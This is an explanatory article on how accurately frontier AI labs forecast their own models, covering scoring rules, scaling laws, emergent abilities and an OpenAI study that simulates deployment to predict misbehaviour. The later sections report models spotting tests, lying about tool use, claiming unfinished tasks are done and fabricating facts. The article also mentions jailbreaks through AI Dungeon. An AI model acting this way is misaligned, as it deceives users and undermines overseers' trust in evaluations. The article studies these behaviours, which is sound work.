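# How well frontier AI labs have predicted their own systems

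## What a lab's forecast is and how to score it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models of their time. They often make predictions about their own products. Engineers estimate how well a model will perform before its training has finished. Safety teams write down which dangerous abilities they expect next, how people will misuse them and how well the safeguards will work. Chief executives tell interviewers when they expect AI to take over programming or research. Regulators have also begun to ask for predictions. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) commit to estimating when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built so far.

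An insider is someone who works at a frontier lab when making the forecast. Former employees are counted as former insiders. Insiders may forecast better than outsiders because they can see things outsiders cannot, but expertise in AI has not always helped. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts.

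### Five kinds of statement

Much of what a lab publishes about the future is not a forecast, though people often grade it as one.

A dated forecast names an event and a time. For example, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, by which it meant, among other things, systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of such claims, lists this forecast under 2027. Once the date has passed, anyone can compare the forecast with what happened, though people may still disagree about whether it came true.

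A target is something the lab will try to do, such as OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment goal of working out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. A team can sensibly adopt a goal that it thinks it has a 20% chance of reaching, because the goal makes everyone work harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, describes its safety goals as "ambitious, yet achievable" and "not hard commitments", and says they are meant to act as a forcing function. Holden Karnofsky explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if a company has announced that training a model with certain abilities is unsafe without certain protections, it will hopefully try very hard to have the protections ready, since falling short would be embarrassing. Missing a target is therefore weak evidence about what the people who set it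 believed.

A conditional warning has the form "this could be misused" or "if X, then Y could follow". Anthropic warns in the same policy that automating AI research could make every other threat on its list develop very quickly. A year without misuse does not refute such a warning, because nobody may have tried or the safeguards may have worked. A test in which the model gave would-be attackers no useful help would count against it.

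A statement that something "may" happen is weaker still. Anthropic writes that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", which is true whether or not models ever do this. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay on the language of American intelligence reports, Sherman Kent wanted analysts to keep "possible" for things whose odds they could not estimate, and he listed "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms. But when the CIA asked its analysts what probability they attached to such words, the most common answer for both "might" and "could" was 50%. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* records that 66% and 60% of them, respectively, answered within ten points of that. So readers can take such a word to mean about 50% even when the writer meant to give no odds.

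The last kind is a promise about the lab's own conduct. Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. Breaking this promise would be a breach of faith, and only incidentally a forecasting error. In the same table row of its policy, Anthropic also says that it expects to keep meeting a stricter standard it recommends for the whole industry, but that it can't guarantee this. A single row can therefore mix promises with expectations, so anyone grading a document like this has to assess each sentence separately.

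### From a sentence to a score

The first step in grading a forecast is to resolve it, which means deciding by a stated rule whether it came true. *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, by Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, says that ordinary scoring requires an event defined well enough that people can settle whether it occurred, and a number for how likely the forecaster thought it was. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a grantmaker's survey of old predictions, includes both well-worded and badly worded forecasts. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is harder to check because "reliable" doesn't specify a level of accuracy.

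Graders can score some vague forecasts by extracting the most reasonable checkable version, as Armstrong and Sotala recommend, without inflating claims they dislike or shrinking claims they favour. People can still disagree about what a forecast meant. In 1949 the novelist Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". The grading behind *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) marked this as incorrect, and a reader objected. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years after Heinlein wrote, so the objection has some merit unless "space travel" meant commercial trips for the public.

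Once the outcomes are known, probability forecasts can be scored on calibration and accuracy. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match frequencies: of all the things a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. Accuracy is how close each forecast was to what happened. Someone who gives 50% to heads on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone predict a particular toss. Simple right-or-wrong marking ignores how confident each forecast was. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that it cannot separate two forecasts on the same side of the cut-off, so 51% and 99% get the same score.

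Two formulas do better, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the mathematics of both. Write p for the probability that a forecaster gives to an event, and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then, for a single forecast:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −log₂(the probability given to what actually happened)

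A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on many forecasts. Lower is better for both scores, though some websites flip the sign of the log score. The log score is in bits here because we use base-2 logarithms. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) argues that the log score has an advantage over rival scores because it can be interpreted directly in terms of probabilities and information.

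Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If someone believes the chance is q but announces p, her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change the second term, so her expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Many reasonable-looking scores are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gives the example of a score equal to the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, where higher is better. Under that rule, someone who knows that a die shows six about 17% of the time averages 0.72 by saying 17% and 0.80 by saying 5%, so she does better by exaggerating.

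In an invented example, the question is whether a lab's next model will score above 90% on a certain mathematics test by 30 June. Ruth, who works at the lab, puts the chance at 80%. Paul, who doesn't work there, puts it at 40%. The last row is for someone who always says 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Log score, if it happens | Log score, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
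| Ruth (80%) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Paul (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.32 bits | 0.74 bits |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If the model passes, Ruth beats Paul by one bit, because she gave passing twice the probability that he did (80% against 40%). If it fails, Paul beats Ruth by 1.58 bits, because he gave failure three times the probability that she did (60% against 20%).

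One question reveals very little about a forecaster's skill, since even a perfectly calibrated person who says 80% gets a Brier score of 0.64 one time in five. But two scores can disagree even over many questions. Suppose Ruth says 80% and Paul says 40% on each of a hundred questions, and 61 of the events happen. Ruth wins on the Brier score, averaging 0.274 to Paul's 0.282, but Paul wins on the log score, averaging 1.094 bits to her 1.102. The log score penalizes a confident miss relatively more heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. A narrow win on only one of the two scores is therefore not good evidence of better forecasting.

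Ruth and Paul both did worse than the person who said 50% a hundred times. Always saying 50% is a baseline, a simple forecast that a good one has to beat. On yes-or-no questions about AI, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* found a Brier score of 0.207 for the site's community of forecasters, against 0.25 for always saying 50%. The community beat the baseline, but not by much. Open Philanthropy adds that forecasts on AI questions, 64 of them yes-or-no and 88 numerical, did worse than the average for all questions on the site. That may only mean that AI questions are harder, so comparing forecasters who answered different questions can be very misleading.

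A coin flip is often too weak a baseline, because it takes no insight to predict that a leading lab will release a better model within a year. For most questions about AI, the baseline to beat is "no change" or a straight line through the recent trend.

### What insiders can see

Insiders have privileged access that outsiders lack, and different kinds of access help with different questions. Buck Shlegeris discusses several of them in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, writing as a well-connected outside safety researcher.

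Access to unreleased models should help a lab's insiders forecast what its next release will do. OpenAI finished the main phase of GPT-4's training about seven months before the public saw it, and kept o1, its first "reasoning" model, secret for about ten months. During that time, insiders could find out what each model did by using it. Buck thinks this head start has since shrunk because competition pushes labs to release sooner.

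Training results are evidence about how fast progress will go over a longer period. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how best to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. Buck also believes OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that one way of training AI agents would not bring massive gains by itself.

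Records of how customers use a model and how its safeguards perform should help forecast misuse, misbehaviour and jailbreaks (inputs that make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse). Buck rates knowledge of safety training and misuse prevention as the most important thing insiders have. Company plans help forecast release dates, spending and how much of its own work the lab will hand over to AI. They are much less useful for predicting what a competitor will do or how the public will react.

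Lab employees have a limited information advantage, because they mostly learn about their own company, and labs keep some projects closed even to staff. ChatGPT's reception surprised even the people who had built it. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in information between an outside researcher and the chief executive. Overall, he estimates that working at a frontier lab is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the median view among the lab staff he asked was similar. This is a guess about how useful the information is for making AI go well, and he has not measured anyone's forecasting. If it is roughly right, insiders should have their largest edge on questions about their own models that resolve within months, and very little edge on questions about 2030.

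### Why the record is hard to grade

Many of the best-known forecasts are worded too loosely to score well. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI would soon write 90% of code, he didn't say whose code he meant. Forecasts also rarely include probabilities, and verbal phrases are a poor substitute because people interpret them differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent, one of the analysts, meant about a 65% chance, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, their figures ran from 20% to 80%. Even the European code lets a company estimate a range of dates without giving probabilities. Readers can check whether such a range was right, but they can't check its calibration unless the company states its confidence.

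Outcome data are a separate problem because often only the lab has them. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had achieved two of its published safety goals: launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. The company set the goals, did the work and judged the results. It may well have judged fairly, but outsiders cannot independently confirm the contents of an internal report.

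Unlike weather forecasters, labs can also change the outcomes they predict. Suppose a lab predicts that criminals will use its next model to write malicious software, so it releases the model with strong filters, and no wave of attacks follows. The prediction may have been wrong, or it may have led the lab to prevent the attacks. Similarly, a lab that predicts a spring release can hurry the release. When a lab controls the outcome, a correct forecast is evidence of determination at least as much as of foresight.

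A lab's record can look better or worse depending on which forecasts people remember. Open Philanthropy observes that people who think long-range forecasting works list a few prescient examples, while people who think it hopeless list a few disasters. Labs' failed forecasts get more attention, since a chief executive's failed prediction makes a better story than an engineer's correct one. Graders can reduce this bias by choosing what to grade before looking at the results. Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, took the names of the people to grade from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The State of AI Report, an annual review, grades every prediction it makes. Of 69 so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. But a 48% hit rate could be excellent for long shots or dismal for safe bets, and the tally doesn't show how hard the predictions were.

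Most of these difficulties can be avoided by comparing a lab's forecast with a simple baseline and with forecasts that outsiders made on the same question at the same time. The first comparison avoids crediting a lab for predicting the obvious, and the second avoids blaming it for missing what everyone missed. The timing matters because someone forecasting December's results in November has most of the year to learn from. Outsiders' forecasts exist for some questions. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people forecast AI's benchmark results and real-world effects for that year. If a lab gave no probability, the comparison can only show roughly who was closer. Beating the baseline may show skill, but without outsiders' forecasts on the same question, it cannot show that being inside the lab helped.

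## Predicting a model's abilities from smaller training runs

Labs make their most precise forecasts about a number called the loss. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Its loss is the average negative log probability it gave to the correct token, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a one-in-eight chance would have a loss of 3 bits.

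### Fitting a curve to small runs

A frontier training run costs too much for a lab to repeat it with different settings and keep the best result. Engineers therefore train a series of much smaller models by the same method, measure the loss of each on text that none of them saw in training, and fit a curve to the results. This curve is a scaling law. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it the form:

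L(C) = aCᵇ + c

C is compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The engineers estimate a, b and c from the small runs, then put the planned large run's compute into the formula to predict its loss.

In an invented example, three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and end with losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28 bits. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.8 times as much as the one before, so the next four lower it by 0.256, 0.205, 0.164 and 0.131. A run with a million units, which is four tenfold increases above the largest of the three, should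 therefore end at about 1.52 bits.

Now suppose the third run had ended at 2.30 instead of 2.28, perhaps because someone picked a slightly poor setting. The same arithmetic then gives 1.68 for the large run, so an error of 0.02 grows to 0.16. The estimate of c changes even more, from 1.00 to 1.40. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem in real training runs. Its curves, fitted to small runs, extrapolated well across a factor of about ten. Beyond that, curves fitted to different samples of runs diverged, mainly because the estimates of c varied so much.

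They also found that the small runs need far more tuning than researchers usually give them. With 4 combinations of settings at each model size, no scaling law was visible. With 64, one was visible but imprecise, and an accurate one required 256.

Mistakes of this kind have been expensive. A fuller version of the formula gives separate terms to the size of the model (N) and the amount of training text (D):

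L(N, D) = c + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Compute is roughly proportional to model size (N) times the amount of training text (D), so the fitted curve can also be used to divide a compute budget between them. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concluded that as the budget grows, model size should grow much faster than training text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate, a result known as the "Chinchilla" laws. According to Lourie and colleagues, several early language models were trained on too little text because of the 2020 conclusion. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices that matter most in small models, such as which parameters to count.

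### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI made two forecasts of this kind before GPT-4 had finished training. One was of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The company fitted a curve to the losses of models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction, which was highly accurate, shortly after the run started and without partial results.

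The other forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. The quantity of interest was the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. This time the small models used at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI fitted a curve to the logarithm of the pass rate:

−(average log pass rate) = α/Cᵏ

This method only works for problems that the small models sometimes solve, since a success rate of zero has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult the smaller models found them. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information it had before training began. The report graphs only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than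 predicted on the easiest problems.

These were good forecasts. GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored 48.1% on HumanEval and GPT-4 scored 67.0%, so a forecast of no change would have been off by about 19 points. But OpenAI gave no probabilities or ranges, so nobody can check its calibration. It published the predictions together with the results and kept GPT-4's compute secret, so outsiders could not make a rival forecast. OpenAI also had some control over the outcome. It had designed its training methods to behave predictably, and engineers who see that the loss is higher than predicted can look for a fault and fix it.

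The report includes a case where extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. OpenAI doesn't mention forecasting performance on this task, and presents it as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. It said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

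### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

A year earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a lab can predict a model's loss without being able to predict its abilities.

A clear example of an ability that improves abruptly with model size is three-digit addition by versions of GPT-3. Every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%. Its versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

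Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day. The loss is an average over a huge range of text, and three-digit sums are a tiny part of that text, so a model's ability to add can change quickly while the loss barely moves. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call such abilities "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody can predict it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

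The GPT-4 forecasts are consistent with the Anthropic paper, which is about abilities that small models show almost no sign of. OpenAI predicted pass rates on problems that its small models could sometimes solve.

### Are the jumps real?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if all five digits are right. If it gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

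| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, but someone who sees only the right column will think the model could hardly add and then suddenly learned how. The digits aren't independent, as the three researchers concede, but assuming they are gives results that match the published graphs quite well.

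"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability as models grow result from how their answers are scored. It used GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the scoring counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With many more test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic scored above chance. The paper also examined the jumps that an earlier researcher had labelled in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

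This also helps explain why OpenAI's method worked. The negative logarithm of p⁵ is five times the negative logarithm of p, so if the loss on each digit follows a power law, the negative logarithm of the pass rate does too. Fitting the logarithm instead of the pass rate itself removes the distortion.

One objection is that people who use a model to add want the right answer, so four correct digits out of five are no use to them. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Still, researchers can forecast a sharp rise in an ability if they first measure the right smoothly changing quantity in small models. To do that, they must already have thought of the ability.

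Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, point out that a model's answer also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. If the probability of the right option rises from 30% to 40% while that of a wrong one rises from 20% to 50%, the model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than before. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When the researchers measured that probability relative to the other options, this was true for only 40%. Switching to the Brier score did not restore the relationship, although the "mirage" paper had used that score to make jumps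 disappear.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) take a third position, that luck determines when a jump in ability happens. Training begins from random numbers, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao's team trained hundreds of small models that differed only in these starting numbers. On an addition task, models of the same size often split into those that had learned the skill and those that had not, with few in between. The share that had learned it rose gradually with size, but researchers who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump.

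The split remained when they used a continuous measure of error, so the marking scheme can't fully explain it. They found something similar in a real language model with half a billion parameters, after scrambling its last layers and retraining it 80 times. A version three times as large learned the task every time. A survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that better measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

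None of these experiments used a frontier-sized model, because nobody can afford to train one 80 times. If the same thing happens at that scale, a forecast of a particular skill should be a probability, such as a 70% chance that the next model can do it, rather than a single curve like each of the GPT-4 forecasts.

### How far benchmark forecasts reach

Since 2025, researchers have measured how often and how far people can extrapolate scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that labs use to compare models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Small changes in set-up also affected the trends. On one test of common sense, one group's scores followed a smooth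 curve and another group's an irregular one, partly because the groups offered different numbers of answer choices.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports more successful forecasts by a team at Apple. The team trained 130 models and fitted a curve relating compute directly to the logarithm of accuracy, much as OpenAI had done. On 12 benchmarks, its forecasts for larger models missed by 2 percentage points on average and by 5.6 points at worst, on school mathematics problems. But the larger models used at most 6.7 times as much compute as the largest models used to fit the curve, whereas OpenAI had extrapolated by a factor of a thousand.

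In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried a version of OpenAI's formula on Pythia, a family of open models, using the same kind of mathematics problem. The forecasts were reliable only if the largest model in the fit was within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. OpenAI did well with a gap of about 1,000 times. It may have had better-controlled training runs, or an easier target, since it had excluded the problems with the weakest signal. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they don't have access to OpenAI's training runs.

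Loss has become a weaker guide to a model's abilities now that labs judge models on hard reasoning. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy et al., 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text and compared the ranking with their scores on six difficult benchmarks. The average correlation was only 0.36. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted each next step in expert solutions. Rankings based on a combination of these measures reached a correlation of 0.81. Measures of this type also roughly halved the error in forecasting a model's later accuracy from early in its training, over an 18-fold range of compute.

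Predicting from small runs has two more problems. The first is that accuracy on a single task is noisy. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) again found that it varied considerably between saved versions of the same model, particularly when the model was small. The second is that labs often change their training data between models. Lourie and colleagues rely on the finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities, but this holds only while the data stay the same. They write that when the data change, small experiments have limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes.

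### Predicting a new model from its public scores

Outsiders, who have no small training runs to fit, can use the scores that labs and independent testers publish. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 of these scores, covering 23% of the possible combinations of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. They found that two numbers per model account for most of the variation. One is general ability, and the other is roughly a leaning towards some subjects over others, such as towards coding and away from competition mathematics. Their program, BenchPress, estimates both numbers from a new model's known scores and uses them to fill in the missing scores.

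The two researchers, both at Microsoft Research, tested this on 27 models from 2025. For each one, BenchPress could use only the scores of earlier models and one, five or ten of the new model's own.

| Known scores of the new model | Median error, in points | Median error, as a share of the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 | 15.6% |
| 5 | 4.83 | 8.4% |
| 10 | 2.57 | 5.0% |

The error in the last row is too low because Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 40 public scores and ten are known, the median of all 40 errors lies between the tenth and eleventh smallest errors on the 30 predicted scores. In a separate test, they hid half of each model's scores and measured the error only on those. The median was 4.6 points, even though BenchPress could also use data from models released later. A typical error of about five points is therefore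 more realistic. Predictions that close are still useful, because running the same benchmark with different testing software can shift a score by more than five points.

With BenchPress, outsiders who know nothing about a model's size, compute or training data can reconstruct most of its benchmark results once a handful are public. But the model must already be finished and tested, and many of the published scores come from the developers themselves. The researchers did not test BenchPress without any known scores, which is the situation outsiders face before a release. An insider could run five cheap benchmarks on the unreleased model and apply the same public method, so much of the lab's advantage on this kind of question is getting the first few scores earlier. Only a lab with its own small training runs can compute a forecast before the model exists, as OpenAI did.

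### From scores to usefulness and harm

Economists and governments want to know about jobs and safety, but Schaeffer and colleagues observed in 2024 that it is difficult to translate a model's loss into either. A benchmark score is somewhat closer, but HumanEval consists of short, self-contained functions, so a correct forecast of the pass rate doesn't show how much of a programmer's job the model can do. Ganguli and colleagues made a small attempt to connect scale with commercial value by using language models as recommendation systems, which already earn companies money. They found that larger models did increasingly well with very little preparation, though this doesn't show how many businesses would pay for the work.

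Harm is even harder to predict, because it depends on what people try to do with a model. The same paper describes AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3. Players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject. This gave them general access to GPT-3 through a product meant for one purpose, an outcome OpenAI could have missed even if it had predicted the model's loss perfectly.

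## Predicting how often a new model will misbehave

How often a model misbehaves depends on what people ask it to do, so a scaling law fitted to small training runs can't predict it. OpenAI instead takes real chats that people had with an existing model, has the unreleased model write the next turn, and counts the bad replies. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this deployment simulation and test it on OpenAI's own models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). Their work is the most rigorous record of a lab forecasting its own product. They published numerical predictions and a scoring rule in advance, and reported the results that went against them.

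### How the simulation works

Labs usually test a new model's safety with prompts written or picked because they are likely to make it misbehave. These tests can show that a model is capable of failing badly, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail with ordinary users. Models can often recognise a test, and may then behave better than they would with real users. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use. It classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

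The simulation has five steps:

1. The team picks random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes a reply to each message.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader, which is another AI model with fixed instructions, checks each reply for every listed kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, which the team freezes.
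5. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

In an invented example, a user asked the old model for the population of Peru, got an answer, and then asked how many times larger Brazil's population is. The team keeps both questions and the first answer, and the new model answers the second question. If the grader flags 20 out of 100,000 such replies for pretending to look something up, the forecast for that behaviour is 20 per 100,000.

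The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't capture how users would have responded to the new model. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates in early trials.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and around 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excludes business accounts, software built on OpenAI's models, and chats with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover only part of how people use the models.

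The grader, GPT-5, looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content or responses that OpenAI disallows, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern the model's honesty and conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task when it has not. Since the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, its consistent mistakes should largely cancel out when the two are compared. But the rates measure how often GPT-5 flagged misbehaviour, which may differ from how often the model misbehaved.

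### Three predictions about GPT-5.4

The team made blind forecasts only for GPT-5.4. Its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were reconstructions, made after those models were already in use. For GPT-5.4 it registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation would beat a "no change" baseline, which assumes that GPT-5.4 misbehaves exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did.
- It would beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. This test covers nine of the 20 categories.
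- No new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies.

The team scored the first two with a version of the log score, treating each real reply as a yes-or-no question ("will this reply be harassment?") and the forecast rate as the probability of yes.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release it made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April it registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the new forecasts were also blind. The team then found two mistakes in the baselines and corrected them, having already seen the outcomes. Williams and colleagues give the results for all three stages. In this table, p is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good.

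| Stage | Categories where the simulation beat "no change" | p | Categories where it beat Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, revised but blind | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, baselines corrected | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The first hypothesis failed at every stage. In the corrected analysis, the simulation scored slightly worse on average than "no change". It had looked slightly better in the April version only because someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

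One number can matter this much because the score gives far more weight to common misbehaviour than to rare misbehaviour. The simulation did worse than the "no change" forecast on fabricated facts and better on extremism, but the loss was about 70 times as large as the gain, even though the rate of extremist content rose more than fivefold. Someone who cares mainly about rare and serious harms could reasonably prefer a different score. But the team chose this one in advance, and on this score OpenAI would have done about as well by copying the old rates.

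The evidence for the second hypothesis is better but still weak. The only forecasts made before the release did not pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the team says the final result is not confirmatory because it corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The baseline was also crude, because the team converted test results into real-world rates by fitting a line for each category through just three earlier models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the Challenging Prompts on non-violent crime, so this method predicted 0.7 bad replies per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

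The third hypothesis held, since the audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. The 0.003% threshold comes from the sample size. A behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The team assumed that its auditor would notice anything that occurred at least ten times, but there is little evidence for this. Predicting nothing new was also fairly safe, because the team knew of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 series.

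### Directions and correlations

The simulation looks better at predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common. The team made these predictions by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one. Across three releases and the nine categories covered by Challenging Prompts, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of about 84% of the large changes correctly.

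The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted a tie each time, which the team counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. When small changes are also included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

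For GPT-5.4, the simulation also came closer than "no change" in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This suggests that the simulation detects real changes. But "no change" is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which ones those will be.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and model. Most of that correlation comes from differences between categories that persist from one model to the next. For example, OpenAI's models conceal uncertainty hundreds of times per 100,000 replies but produce extremist content only a few times. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a prediction of no change.

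Typical errors are also similar. OpenAI's own summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, such as predicting 15 or 6.7 when the true value is 10. For GPT-5.4, predicting "no change" also gives a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

### Calculator hacking, the largest miss

These are some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in flagged replies per 100,000:

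| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
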